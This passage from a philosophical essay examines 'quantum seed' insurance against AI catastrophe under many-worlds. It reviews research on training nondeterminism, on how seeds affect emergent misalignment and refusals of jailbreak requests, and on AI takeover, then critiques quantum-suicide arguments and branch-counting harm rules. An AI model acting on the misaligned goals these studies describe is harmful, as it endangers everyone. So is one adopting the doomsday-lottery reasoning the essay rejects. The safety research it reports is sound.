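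A developer could also use a quantum seed to set the network's random starting parameters or to shuffle the data before training starts. These two steps supply all the deliberate randomness in the runs described in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). In groups of five models, the standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both varied. Either step alone thus produces most of the variation.

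A seed is even easier to supply at inference. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and a random draw picks one. Software called SGLang lets users set a seed for each request, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. But the seed changes only the draw and leaves the model's parameters the same, so a model with dangerous goals would presumably have those goals in every branch and express them in different words.

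### How deterministic the systems are

The premise that computers are largely deterministic also needs correcting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the random draw switched off so that it always took the most likely next word. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, or word fragments, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

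Rounding explains the difference. A computer with limited precision evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, so the order of addition can change the result. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The server would give identical answers to an identical set of requests, but no user controls what others ask. When the researchers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

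Training is also noisy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, traces the noise to the stage that calculates how to adjust the parameters, where processors may add their results in whatever order they finish. The small differences this causes can grow. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that changing a single parameter early in training made two otherwise identical runs diverge. The same change later in training did not, and networks that had already been through pretraining, the long first stage, were far more stable.

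Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much randomness in training affects safety behaviour. They gave 150 models the same safety training and compared how often each one refused about 3,200 harmful requests. Refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 on average between models built on the same pretraining run, and at 0.811 between models whose pretraining had used the same data but different seeds. The researchers then ran one pretraining twice on their own machines with the same seed. Models from the two runs correlated at only 0.851, so processor noise alone produced most of the drop in correlation that a new seed did.

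None of these experiments tested whether the noise differs between branches, but it probably does. The order in which processors finish depends on tiny differences in timing, and the load on a server depends on when thousands of people press a key. If Albrecht and Phillips are right that quantum effects shift nerve signals by about a millisecond, the load already varies across branches. Ordinary hardware may therefore already provide much of the insurance. The noise is also a problem for the hash, because keeping the usual seed doesn't guarantee the usual system.

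However, engineers are now removing this noise. DeepSeek built software for V4 that makes pretraining, later training and inference bit-for-bit repeatable, partly because repeatable runs are easier to debug. *Detent* (2026) lists several systems that make a model's calculations bit-identical between training and use, and SGLang and vLLM offer repeatable modes. SGLang's mode slows inference by about 34% on average, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead. As these methods spread, goedelpilled's premise becomes more accurate, and a quantum seed would add more variation than it does today.

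### How far a seed changes alignment

Varying the seed helps only if some seeds produce a safe system where others would produce a fatal one. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it express harmful aims on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 open models with two seeds each. Two became misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one.

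The three split results support the insurance less than they seem to. The researchers compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, scoring answers from 0 to 10 for alignment. One 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.99 points below its copy with the first seed, which was not statistically significant, and 2.06 points below with the second, which was. Both differences are in the same direction, and the fact that only one is significant doesn't prove that the seeds differ. The two models that failed with both seeds were also among the largest in the study, and the insurance is meant for large models.

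Other experiments found that the seed had modest effects. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained five copies of a small model on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, so all five were still quite harmful. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that a model exaggerated the political leaning of its training data with all three seeds tested. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found language modelling largely stable, with some exceptions.

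The effect may be even smaller in larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked how closely the predictions of differently seeded models agreed during training. The predictions diverged early on, then became similar again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones. But models that make similar predictions about ordinary text may still behave differently in rare, dangerous situations.

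This evidence is thin. Schreiber and Goldstein tried only two seeds, and the largest models in the refusal experiment had a billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that comparisons across several seeds are rare because training large models is expensive. Nobody has measured how often a new seed would determine whether a very capable system tries to take over, so any estimate of that frequency is a guess.

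### When the flips cancel

Suppose the varied seeds have a total weight of 0.001, and a tenth of them, by weight, change the outcome from fatal to safe or from safe to fatal. Suppose also that our credence that the default system is fatal is 1/2. This is uncertainty about a fixed fact, since the default is the same in every branch that runs it.

| Surviving weight | Default fatal | Default safe | Expected |
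|---|---|---|---|
| No varied seeds | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Varied seeds | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.5 |

The seeds save 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of the weight if the default is fatal and destroy the same amount if the default is safe, so the expected surviving weight doesn't change.

More generally, let ε be the weight of the varied seeds and q our credence that the default is fatal. Let f be the share of varied seeds that would rescue a fatal default, and g the share that would ruin a safe one. The expected surviving weight changes by

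ε × (q·f − (1 − q)·g)

If f and g are equal, this is positive only when q is above 1/2. A developer who thinks a system will probably kill everyone should not release it, with or without varied seeds.

The flips also cancel if the default system is drawn at random in the same way as the varied ones. Suppose each seed independently yields a fatal system with probability r. Then q = r, f = 1 − r and g = r, and the change is zero for every r. But developers test the default before release. If the varied systems haven't passed the same tests, they are probably worse on average, and the expected surviving weight falls.

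goedelpilled's post quotes a reply from a Reddit user that makes the general point: the aim should be to avoid an AI catastrophe in as many universes as possible, as measured by the Born rule, and not merely in some universe. (The user added that some branch would survive anyway.) A commenter on LessWrong proposed a compromise, in which the first good worlds count for extra until they make up about half the weight. By that standard the hash is far too timid, because it can never save more than 0.001.

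### What a 5% credence buys

The square-root valuer from the previous section does gain in the example. The expected value rises from 0.5 to about 0.505, and if there is only one world, the insurance loses nothing on average. This favours the insurance even at a 5% credence in many-worlds.

Now suppose the developer is 90% confident that the default is safe, so that q = 0.1, and the other numbers stay the same. If there is only one world, the scheme lowers humanity's chance of survival by 0.00008, or 640,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. If there are many, it raises the square-root value by about 0.00096. Weighted by credences of 95% in one world and 5% in many, the loss is 0.000076 and the gain is 0.000048, so the insurance is not worth taking. It would break even at a credence in many-worlds of about 7.7%. The price of the random numbers is minor compared with the risk of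 running an inferior system.

A defender could make the scheme worthwhile again by shrinking the varied weight to one in a million, but only if there would be no other survivors, because the square root rises very steeply only near zero. If a thousandth of the weight would survive a fatal default anyway, the gain is only about 7% of the loss, whether the varied weight is a thousandth or a millionth.

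### Varying a system believed safe

A developer who believes the default is safe but varies it anyway is choosing to run systems that are more likely to kill people. If the belief is correct, the varied seeds in the example cause extinction in branches with a total weight of 0.0001, which counts as 800,000 deaths under the weight-based rule. The any-branch rule forbids the scheme. As before, extinction does not count as harm under the survival-conditioned rule, and the branch count depends on how finely the quantum number divides the varied weight.

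The developer can't justify the scheme as protection in case the default is fatal, because a harm constraint rules out this sort of trade. The developer also can't say that everyone faces the same risk either way, as the government with two evenly matched policies could, because at q = 0.1 the scheme raises each person's overall risk. So a constraint against causing deaths seems to forbid deliberately varying a system believed safe, unless the varied versions have passed the same tests and look just as safe.

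Using a quantum random number to seed the whole training run, before any testing, is much easier to defend. The developer has to pick some seed, has no reason to think one is safer than another, and can test the resulting system. Storing the number keeps the run repeatable within the branch. A strict any-branch rule would still count against this, since more variety makes a fatal system more likely in at least one branch, but the expected harm is the same as with a seed picked by hand. Chang and colleagues suggest that each new pretraining run may need its own safety testing, and that applies however the developer chose the seed.

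## Quantum Russian roulette and the rule that counts only survivors

As described so far, the survival-conditioned rule ignores branches without survivors, so it treats extinction as harmless. This looks absurd, but some physicists and philosophers have taken the argument behind the rule seriously. The argument was originally about people who gamble with their own lives, and later versions extend it to gambles with everyone's lives.

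### From Squires's roulette to Szegedy's game

O'Brien (2025) recounts in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* that the physicist Euan Squires described a quantum form of Russian roulette in a book first published in 1986. A quantum measurement determines whether the player dies instantly or goes unharmed. On many-worlds, the player dies in one branch and lives in another. Nobody can observe their own instant death, so the player can only observe survival and should always expect to survive. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, thinks Squires may have been the first to publish the idea, though Everett reportedly believed something similar much earlier. The physicist Max Tegmark made it widely known in 1997, and most writers now call it quantum suicide. Quantum immortality extends the same reasoning to every cause of death, on the grounds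 that the person always survives in some branch.

In 2009 Christian Szegedy turned the idea into a game on LessWrong. Sixteen players stake $50,000 each, receive different four-digit binary codes and fall into a drugged sleep. The organizer tosses a quantum coin four times. The player whose code matches the results wakes up and takes the whole $800,000, and the other fifteen die painlessly. Each code comes up in a branch of weight 1/16, so every player wakes up in only one branch, $750,000 richer. Szegedy assumed that the players had no families or close friends, and asked what moral or logical reason remained for refusing to play.

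Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the expected-value calculation is the same for one world as for many. *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience* quotes him as saying that nothing in that calculation corresponds to the comforting thought that each player survives in some world. The organizer might as well pick the winner with a digit of pi. Szegedy found that version much more frightening, because the same fifteen people would then die in every branch. Szegedy was treating certain death as especially bad, as those who value surviving weight concavely did with extinction.

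### The doomsday lottery

Many people would refuse to play because of the grief their deaths would cause. In *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, Bruce (2004) reports that believers in many-worlds gave this excuse for declining a similar gamble. Bruce found it disturbingly weak because a person without dependents can't use it.

In the Quantum Doomsday Lottery, a later thought experiment from LessWrong, one device buys a lottery ticket with numbers drawn from quantum bits, and another puts the buyer to sleep. If the ticket loses, a third device destroys the Earth. The buyer is rich in every branch where anybody wakes up, and nobody is left to grieve in the losing branches. If grief were the only thing wrong with quantum Russian roulette, the doomsday lottery would be an improvement.

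Bruce had already imagined an even larger scheme, in which everyone on Earth wears a cap that monitors brain waves and a network annihilates the planet as soon as one person feels unhappy. The reasoning behind the roulette implies that this would give the human race everlasting bliss.

### The argument step by step

The case for ignoring fatal branches has four steps.

1. Every outcome of the measurement occurs, so the victim is alive and well in some branch.
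2. Death comes instantly and without warning, so the victim experiences nothing bad in the other branches.
3. A branch in which a person experiences nothing counts neither for nor against what we do to that person.
4. We may therefore drop the fatal branches and rescale the rest to a total weight of 1.

The first step is the many-worlds interpretation, the second describes the machine, and the fourth is arithmetic. Only the third is a claim about value, and no physics supports it.

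SforSingularity, whose post quotes Nesov, suggests why the third step is tempting. The post draws the future as a branching tree and describes an urge to mark exactly one path through it as "really me". If that path can never end, it must run through the branch with the prize, and the people who die on the other paths were somebody else. SforSingularity thinks the urge is mistaken, because the copies don't differ in any way that could make one of them the real one. Mallah splits the mistake into two beliefs. The first, that a consciousness follows one path at random, does little harm as a rule of thumb for making decisions, but the second, that it chooses only among paths that continue, produces the fallacy.

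The last step rescales the remaining branches, so the rule permits any instant, painless killing that leaves the victim unharmed in some branch, however little weight that branch has.

Almost every instant killing leaves some branch in which the victim survives. Bruce points out that a single extra photon reaching the eye might warn a pedestrian of an approaching truck, and that air molecules might even push someone out of its way. Similarly, a weapon will fail to fire in some branch. A killer could therefore satisfy the rule without a quantum device by using a method that is quick, painless and unlikely to leave anyone injured.

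### Whose survival counts

One version of the rule counts only branches in which the victim survives, and another counts branches in which anybody does. When there are several victims, we have to apply the first version to each player separately, using the branches in which that player survives, and then add the results. No branch of Szegedy's game leaves all sixteen players alive, so requiring all of them to survive would leave no branches to evaluate.

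The table compares the game with two devices that kill in branches of total weight 0.99, one aimed at a single bystander and the other at all 8 billion people.

| Act | Victim must survive | Any survivor will do | Weight-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy's game | 0 | 15 deaths | 15 deaths |
| Killing one bystander | 0 | 0.99 of a death | 0.99 of a death |
| Killing everyone | 0 | 0 | 7.92 billion deaths |

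The victim-survives version permits all three acts. The anyone-survives version forbids the game and the murder of a bystander but permits the third act, so a murderer could make the killing acceptable by adding the rest of humanity to the victims. If the device spared a single hermit, the count would jump from zero to nearly 7.92 billion.

Neither version includes consent as a factor. Szegedy's players choose to enter, but the figures would be the same if the organizer had drugged sixteen strangers and taken their savings. In the doomsday lottery, one person buys a ticket and billions of others, who never agreed and get no share of the prize, die in almost every branch.

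A defender could add consent as a separate requirement. We need permission even for some harmless things, such as borrowing a coat. But if the victim loses nothing by dying in the other branches, killing a sleeping stranger would be wrong only in the way that drugging or trespassing is wrong. Anyone who thinks consent matters far more for the game than for borrowing a coat already believes that the players lose something by playing. Mallah worries that some believers would skip consent and might, for example, kill a very poor man in the belief that he would find himself in a better place.

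### Objecting before the shot

In the Literary Hub excerpt, Carroll tests the argument by applying it to a single world. If somebody sneaks up behind you and shoots you dead before you notice, there is no "you" left to be upset, so by the logic of the roulette you shouldn't mind. Most people do mind, and Carroll thinks they are right to. While we are alive, many of our plans and hopes concern the rest of our lives, and we may object now to somebody cutting our lives short. We may likewise want a long life for all our future selves.

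*Quantum immortality sounds exactly like the mythical hell* also argues that the present person is the one who decides. It imagines a pill that causes violent diarrhoea and makes people believe that taking it was a good idea. Everyone who has taken the pill recommends it, but their recommendations are no reason to take it. The winners of Szegedy's game are equally unreliable witnesses, because the game has killed everyone who might have complained.

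A believer in quantum immortality can reply that the roulette differs from murder in a single world because the victim still has a future in another branch. O'Brien makes this reply to a similar objection from David Wallace. If a person is only a chain of psychological continuity, the roulette leaves the chain unbroken, and the person has merely failed to divide in two.

With this reply, the argument no longer excuses murder in a small single world, but it still does in a large one. Mallah describes an ordinary universe so big that it contains many near-copies of Earth and everyone on it. When a man there plays with a plain revolver, half his copies die and half live. Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, treats quantum immortality as a special case of a "multiverse immortality" that requires only a very large universe and a suitable view of copies. If a survivor elsewhere is enough, the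 man with the gun is excused in such a universe even without quantum branching. The defender could require the survivor and the victim to have branched from the same earlier person, but would then have to explain why a shared past matters so much when the survivor's experiences would be the same without it.

Carroll also says that selves on different branches are separate people, like identical twins. If you had just seen one result of a quantum measurement and a philanthropist demanded a dollar from you because your counterpart who saw the other result was receiving a million, you would have no reason to pay. By the same logic, the winner's money doesn't compensate the fifteen sleepers in the winner's branch or the player's counterparts in the other fifteen branches.

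Those counterparts exist only if branching happens before death. If the two coincide exactly, no separate person ever lives in the fatal branch. O'Brien limits the discussion to such idealized cases and questions whether there is always a definite interval between branching and observation. In Szegedy's game, however, the coin tosses come before the killings. By the time the machine kills, each fatal branch contains a sleeping person, so it is killing someone rather than merely preventing a split.

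### Lost weight

Mallah's main objection concerns how much of a person is left after the game. Mallah calls the amount of consciousness its measure, and assumes that a person's measure in a branch is proportional to the branch's weight. An outcome then has what he calls an effective probability:

effective probability = measure that sees the outcome ÷ total measure

In an ordinary experiment the total measure stays constant, so it does no harm to treat measure and effective probability as the same thing. They differ when some of the player's selves die. A player in Szegedy's game has a measure of 1 beforehand and 1/16 afterwards. The effective probability that a surviving self is rich is (1/16) ÷ (1/16) = 1, but only because the denominator has shrunk. The winning branch contains no more consciousness than it would have if the losers had lived.

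Mallah suggests that most people who accept many-worlds would value a choice by multiplying the measure in each branch by the quality of life there and adding the results. Suppose the quality of life is 1 ordinarily, 1.5 after winning, and 0.9 after losing $50,000. The table gives the values for one player.

| Choice | Mallah's sum | Average among surviving selves |
|---|---|---|
| Don't play | 1 | 1 |
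| Play, losers live | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Play, losers die | 0.09 | 1.5 |

The lethal game ranks last by Mallah's sum and first by the average that ignores the dead. By Mallah's sum, it would beat staying at home only if winning made life more than 16 times as good. *Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012) compares the lethal and nonlethal lotteries without a formula. If nobody dies, somebody still wins the money, so a preference for the lethal lottery should depend almost entirely on whether you would rather be dead than lose your stake.

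Mallah also asks what would happen if the losers took several minutes to bleed to death. Everyone would then agree that playing was a bad idea. Once those losers have died, the survivors are physically identical to the survivors of an instant version, and the dead players' consciousness has not moved into them. The dying players would presumably regret losing their futures as well as being in pain, and the instant version takes away the same futures. This is a problem for a defender who says that the slow version is worse only because of the suffering.

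The philosopher Paul Tappenden has argued that a person facing death need not divide their expectations in proportion to branch weights. Mallah thinks this works only if a person's total measure, or amount of consciousness, stays constant. The surviving branches would then have to gain consciousness whenever the person died in another branch, although separate branches do not affect one another. Also, if one surviving branch could carry all of the original consciousness, an ordinary measurement that leaves two living observers should double it, which would make measuring a particle's spin morally similar to having a baby.

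This reasoning relies on weight as a measure of how much of a person exists. Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that no way of getting the Born rule out of many-worlds can succeed. If they are right, Mallah can't just assume that measure follows squared amplitude. But this hardly helps the gambler, because quantum theory's successful predictions come from the Born rule, and an interpretation that can't account for it gives us little reason to believe in the other branches.

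Mallah concedes that no set of preferences is correct or incorrect. Somebody might care only that a rich successor exists, and not about its measure. Mallah reports that every advocate of quantum suicide he questioned turned out to want more measure and had confused measure with probability. This is informal evidence from online discussions, though Tegmark later accepted that lost measure undermines the argument. A person with such unusual preferences could use them to justify gambling with their own life, but not with the life of somebody who doesn't share them.

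### When the machine fails

Bruce quotes Tegmark's three conditions for the experiment. The randomness must be quantum, the player must die before they can learn the result, and the machine must be virtually certain to kill rather than injure. Bruce doubts that the first condition is necessary, because the balls in an ordinary lottery, like a tossed coin, already fall differently in different branches. The third condition, near-certain death, is much harder to satisfy.

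Suppose that Szegedy's machine fails with chance e, and that a player who survives a failure is badly injured. For each player, the winning branch has a weight of 1/16 and the branches with a failed killing have a total weight of 15e/16. Szegedy gave the share of surviving selves who are winners as

(1/16) ÷ (1/16 + 15e/16) = 1 ÷ (1 + 15e)

For a lottery with a chance p of winning, the share is p ÷ (p + (1 − p)e). The table compares the game with a lottery in which p is one in 100 million.

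| Failure chance e | Winners among survivors, game | Winners among survivors, lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.5% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 87% | about 1 in a million |
| 5% | 57% | about 1 in 5 million |
| 10% | 40% | about 1 in 10 million |

At a 1% failure rate, 13% of a player's surviving selves wake up injured and $50,000 poorer. Bruce reaches the same million-to-one figure for the lottery. He calculates that rich survivors would outnumber injured ones by a hundred to one only if the machine failed less than once in 10 billion uses, and he doubts that anybody has ever built a machine that reliable.

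The rule handles failures perversely. In the game at e = 1%, each player dies in about 93% of the weight and survives injured in about 0.9%. The survival-conditioned rule ignores the deaths and counts only the injuries, so making the machine deadlier could reduce the harm it counts to zero.

Another LessWrong user thought that Szegedy's formula was far too optimistic. This user argued that a loser picked by the coin can only go on to experience a failed killing, so we should apply the survival condition separately to each result of the coin. A player then has a 1/16 chance of waking as a winner and a 15/16 chance of waking as an injured loser, however rarely the machine fails. Other users replied that this confused two kinds of probability, and Szegedy's formula does give the right share of survivors by weight. But if a person's experience can't end, it is hard to see how the losers' experience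 could cross into the winner's branch, and the second method seems to follow. That method also has the strange result that the chance of waking rich is 6.25% if the machine fails once in a trillion uses and 100% if it never fails.

The same difficulty appears in a thought experiment about a locked room six feet high. At 8:00 a quantum coin determines whether water starts to rise at a foot per minute. The door opens at 8:15, too late for anyone in a flooded room. Beforehand, you would give yourself a 50% chance of standing in water at 8:03. But if you ignore every branch in which you are dead at 8:15, you would be almost certain of staying dry. This calculation leaves out branches with half the total weight, in which somebody spends several terrified minutes drowning. Anyone applying the survival-conditioned rule therefore has to specify when a person must be alive to count, and choosing a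 late enough time excludes a great deal of suffering.

Ordinary accidents kill even less reliably than the machine. According to Bruce, this worried the philosopher David Lewis, who argued in a 2001 lecture that believers in many-worlds should expect to go on living while their bodies deteriorate, always just short of death. If a truck hits you, the branches in which you survive crippled have far more weight than those in which you escape unhurt. David Deutsch replied that most very long lives would come from advances in medicine, and Tegmark replied that consciousness can fade gradually. Mallah offers a more general argument against quantum immortality. If our lives went on forever, almost all our experiences would come after a normal lifespan, so we would be extraordinarily unlikely to find ourselves within one, as we do.

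### The price of rejecting quantum immortality

O'Brien thinks many of the critics have not noticed the unwelcome consequences of their position. O'Brien's targets are "austere" Everettians such as Carroll and Wallace, and perhaps the philosopher David Papineau, who believe in the quantum state and as little else as possible. They don't believe in souls or in any hidden essence that makes one future self the real one.

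Papineau denies that a player who survives has gained evidence for many-worlds. He argues that the theory guarantees a survivor, but the player has learned the more specific fact "I am the survivor", which is no more likely with many worlds than with one. O'Brien answers that if death is instant, there is nobody else the player could have turned out to be, so this fact adds nothing to the fact that someone survived, unless people have hidden essences. Papineau's reasoning would also rule out a popular explanation of why the constants of physics permit life. The explanation is that there are many universes with different constants, and we could only find ourselves in a suitable one. Carroll, Wallace and Papineau himself have expressed some sympathy for this kind of explanation.

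Mallah reaches Papineau's conclusion without relying on essences. If 200 people out of 10 billion play at even odds, about 100 survive whether there is one world or many, so survivors are about equally common on both theories. Mallah allows an exception if the player is the only observer who ever exists. O'Brien's argument therefore seems to be a problem for Papineau's reasoning rather than for everyone who rejects quantum immortality.

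What a player should expect beforehand matters more for a rule about harm. O'Brien distinguishes the question of what will happen from the question of which futures I will find myself in. The Born rule answers the first question. The second concerns only futures that contain a successor of mine, just as the question of what home I could give a child concerns only futures in which I have a child. Wallace's derivation of the Born rule starts from a given set of rewards and so, O'Brien argues, can't settle whether oblivion belongs among them. Wallace admits to having no conclusive argument. Critics must then accept hidden essences, add a basic principle about what it is rational to value, or concede that neither side is objectively right.

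This defence is also limited, because knowing what my survivors would experience doesn't settle whether I should play, just as knowing what home I could give a child doesn't settle whether I should have one. O'Brien also restricts the claim to the value people get from their own experiences, which excludes anything else they care about, such as the people they would leave behind. At most, the defence permits people who truly have such values to gamble with their own lives. If there is no fact about which attitude is correct, a killer has no right to impose one on a victim who holds the other.

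O'Brien ends with a story in which cheap fusion reactors turn out to cause vacuum decay, a change in the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everyone without warning. According to the accepted theory, humanity should expect to die within five minutes, yet the reactors have been running for over twenty years. Shutting them down at once would bring famine and war. People gradually stop worrying, and O'Brien suggests that when no argument settles the matter, it is better to take an attitude people can live with.

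But only survivors are left to adopt this attitude, and the reactors are in effect a doomsday lottery with electricity as the prize. By branch weight, nearly everyone in the story is dead, including those who wanted the reactors stopped. O'Brien notes that the dead have no preferences. But they had preferences while the reactors were running, and a constraint against killing is supposed to protect people while they are alive and can still object.

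## A machine that only splits worlds and the rule that counts branches

The survival-conditioned rule goes wrong by leaving victims out of the sum. A branch-counting rule includes them all, since it counts every branch that contains harm as one, but anyone with a phone can change the number of branches. Universe Splitter, an app for settling trivial disputes, splits a branch in two each time a user presses its button. If the user ignores the answer, the press does nothing except add a branch.

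### Carroll's utility machine

In the Literary Hub excerpt, Carroll imagines a device that splits worlds all day, which he calls a quantum utility maximizing device, or QUMaD. It measures the vertical spin of electrons, then their horizontal spin, and so on. An electron with a definite vertical spin is evenly divided between the two horizontal results, so each measurement produces two branches of equal weight.

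The name QUMaD is a joke about utilitarians, who want to make total well-being as large as possible. If the total is positive and each branch contains a full copy of everybody, every measurement doubles it, and ten measurements multiply it by 1,024. By this count, turning on QUMaD would be the best thing anyone had ever done, although it improves nobody's life and most people never learn that it exists. If total well-being were negative, turning it on would be the worst crime in history, a possibility Carroll sets aside.

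### Diluting a harm

Suppose a device breaks a sleeping stranger's arm if a quantum bit reads 1 and does nothing if it reads 0. The arm breaks in one branch out of two, with a weight of 1/2. Now suppose that if the bit reads 0, the agent runs QUMaD for ten measurements. The harmless branch divides into 1,024 sub-branches, each with a weight of 1/2 × 1/1,024 = 1/2,048. The arm now breaks in 1 branch out of 1,025, but that branch still has a weight of 1/2.

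If a rule forbids acts that cause harm in more than one branch in 1,000, ten idle measurements are enough to make this act permissible. Twenty would bring the share below one in a million. A device that breaks the arm in a branch of weight 0.99 would also cause harm in only 1 of 1,025 branches after ten measurements in the harmless branch. Someone other than the agent could make the measurements. Even a passer-by in the harmless branch who used a quantum measurement to choose a pizza would lower the share a little.

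We might try to close this loophole by counting the harmful branches rather than measuring their share. Only measurements in the harmful branch then make a difference. If the stranger's doctor runs QUMaD ten times before the arm breaks, there are 1,024 branches with a broken arm instead of one, and the agent's offence is 1,024 times as bad. If the rule also counts splits after the injury, a hospital could make the offence worse by using a scanner that detects radioactive decays.

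In general, k measurements in the harmless branch and m in the harmful one produce 2ᵐ harmful branches out of 2ᵐ + 2ᵏ.

| Idle measurements | Harmful branches | All branches | Share | Weight of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 50% | 1/2 |
| Ten in the harmless branch | 1 | 1,025 | 0.1% | 1/2 |
| Ten in the harmful branch | 1,024 | 1,025 | 99.9% | 1/2 |
| Ten in each | 1,024 | 2,048 | 50% | 1/2 |

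In every row, the branches where the stranger has a broken arm make up the same half of the total weight. The idle measurements make nobody in any branch better or worse off.

### Why the branches may have no number

These figures assume that each measurement produces exactly two branches. Many Everettians (supporters of many-worlds) think real branches have no definite number. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, explains that a description with 100 branches at one scale may have 10,000 at a finer scale. At fine enough scales, interference between branches becomes too strong for them to count as separate, but there is no sharp point at which this happens. There is also no reason to expect the ratio of one kind of branch to another to stay even roughly the same as the description gets finer. This matters for a rule about the share of harmful branches, which needs only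 the ratio and not the number of branches.

Wallace (2005), in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, shows that the number of branches depends on how much leftover interference we tolerate when separating them. Lowering the limit from 10 to the power of minus 10 billion to nine-tenths of that would make no detectable difference, but it might drastically change the number of branches. Wallace concludes that there is not even an approximate number. The weight of a large-scale outcome, such as a broken arm, is much less sensitive to such choices.

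Riedel (2025), in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, argues that physicists still need a precise account of what a branch is, and discusses two recent attempts. Taylor and McCulloch look for components of the quantum state that are easy to tell apart but very hard to bring back into interference. Their method can divide the same state in several incompatible ways. Weingarten's method gives a unique division once someone fixes one free parameter, though Riedel worries that it draws a sharp line through a gradual process. Riedel also notes that a finite region with finite energy has room for only finitely many fully distinct branches. So a count may become possible, but a moral rule that used it would depend on a technical parameter with no obvious connection to the harm anyone suffers.

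### Branching indifference

Wallace's 2005 paper defends a principle called branching indifference. It requires a rational agent not to care about a process that only makes the world branch, without rewarding or punishing any of the agent's successors. Running QUMaD is such a process. Wallace needs the principle to derive the Born rule, because the derivation has to show that one branch of weight 1/2 should be treated the same as many smaller branches whose weights add up to 1/2.

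Wallace gives three arguments for it. One starts from the idea that a person about to branch should feel uncertain about which successor they will become. Suppose a measuring device contains a hidden randomizer that displays a number from one to a million whenever the result is heads. The agent doesn't care about the number and probably never sees it. There are now a million successors who get heads and one who gets tails. The agent, however, only gains uncertainty about an irrelevant number, and under ordinary decision theory that shouldn't affect the choice. This argument won't persuade people who think nothing is uncertain when every outcome is sure to happen.

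The next argument is that caring about branching is impractical. Branching is constant, so an agent who cared about it would have to track countless microscopic events and predict all the branching in the rest of the universe's history before making any decision. Wallace compares this to wanting to date only people with a prime number of atoms in their bodies. Nobody could act on such a wish, so it is doubtful that anybody could really have it.

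The last argument is that we can't care about the number of branches if there is no such number.

Branching indifference is a principle about an agent's own rewards, so it doesn't automatically apply to a constraint against harming others. But extending it seems reasonable, because such a constraint exists to protect the people who might get hurt, and the idle measurements do nothing to protect the stranger.

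### Mallah's objections

Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, rejects all three arguments. We can't call the randomizer irrelevant until we know that branching doesn't change the probabilities of outcomes. The practical argument also fails, because what agents can keep track of doesn't affect those probabilities. Mallah also suggests that an agent could influence branching to some extent by producing entropy faster. If so, boiling a kettle in the harmless branch might lower the probability of the stranger's injury far more than ten spin measurements would.

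Mallah agrees that decoherence gives no usable count of branches but denies that the Born rule follows. Probabilities may require a count that many-worlds can't supply, in which case the theory has no probabilities. Other rules use neither branch counts nor weights alone. The philosopher David Albert invented one as a joke, in which a branch's importance is its weight multiplied by the observer's body mass.

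In another of Mallah's examples, a man called Bob can either inherit $1 million or split into two identical copies who inherit $500,000 each. Bob would rather have $1 million than $500,000, but he might still reasonably choose to split, because there would be twice as much of him to enjoy life. Bob's split doubles his measure, whereas a spin measurement, if measure follows weight, only divides the same amount of consciousness between two branches. To use the example in support of QUMaD, a believer would have to show that QUMaD increases measure as Bob's split does.

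These objections seriously weaken Wallace's derivation, but they are little help to an agent who wants to dilute a harm, because that agent needs a positive reason to think the number of branches matters.

### Recent defences of counting

In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja tries to supply one. Wallace had objected that simple branch counting contradicts itself. Suppose you measure a particle's spin, then measure a second particle only if the first result is "up". After the first measurement there are two branches, so the chance of "up" is 1/2. After the second there are three branches, two of which had "up" the first time, so the chance of that same first result has risen to 2/3.

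Khawaja avoids the contradiction by counting branches only at the moment when the agent looks at the result. If you look straight after the first measurement, your credence in "up" should be 1/2. If you keep your eyes shut until the second measurement is over, it should be 2/3. The main argument for this concerns accuracy. Suppose m out of n branches contain a certain outcome, and you give it a credence of δ. Measuring inaccuracy by squared error, the total over all your successors is

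m(1 − δ)² + (n − m)δ²

and it is lowest when δ = m/n. But the sum gives every branch an equal say. If we multiply each branch's error by its weight, the total is lowest when δ equals the weight of the outcome. Khawaja acknowledges that this is the contentious step and defends it by arguing that successors in low-weight branches are just as real to themselves, and would feel pain just as sharply.

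Dilution still works under this rule. If the stranger sleeps until the ten measurements are over, their credence in waking with a broken arm should be 1/1,025, whereas a stranger who woke before the measurements would put it at 1/2. An agent could therefore lower the risk calculated under this rule by choosing a stranger who is likely to sleep through the measurements.

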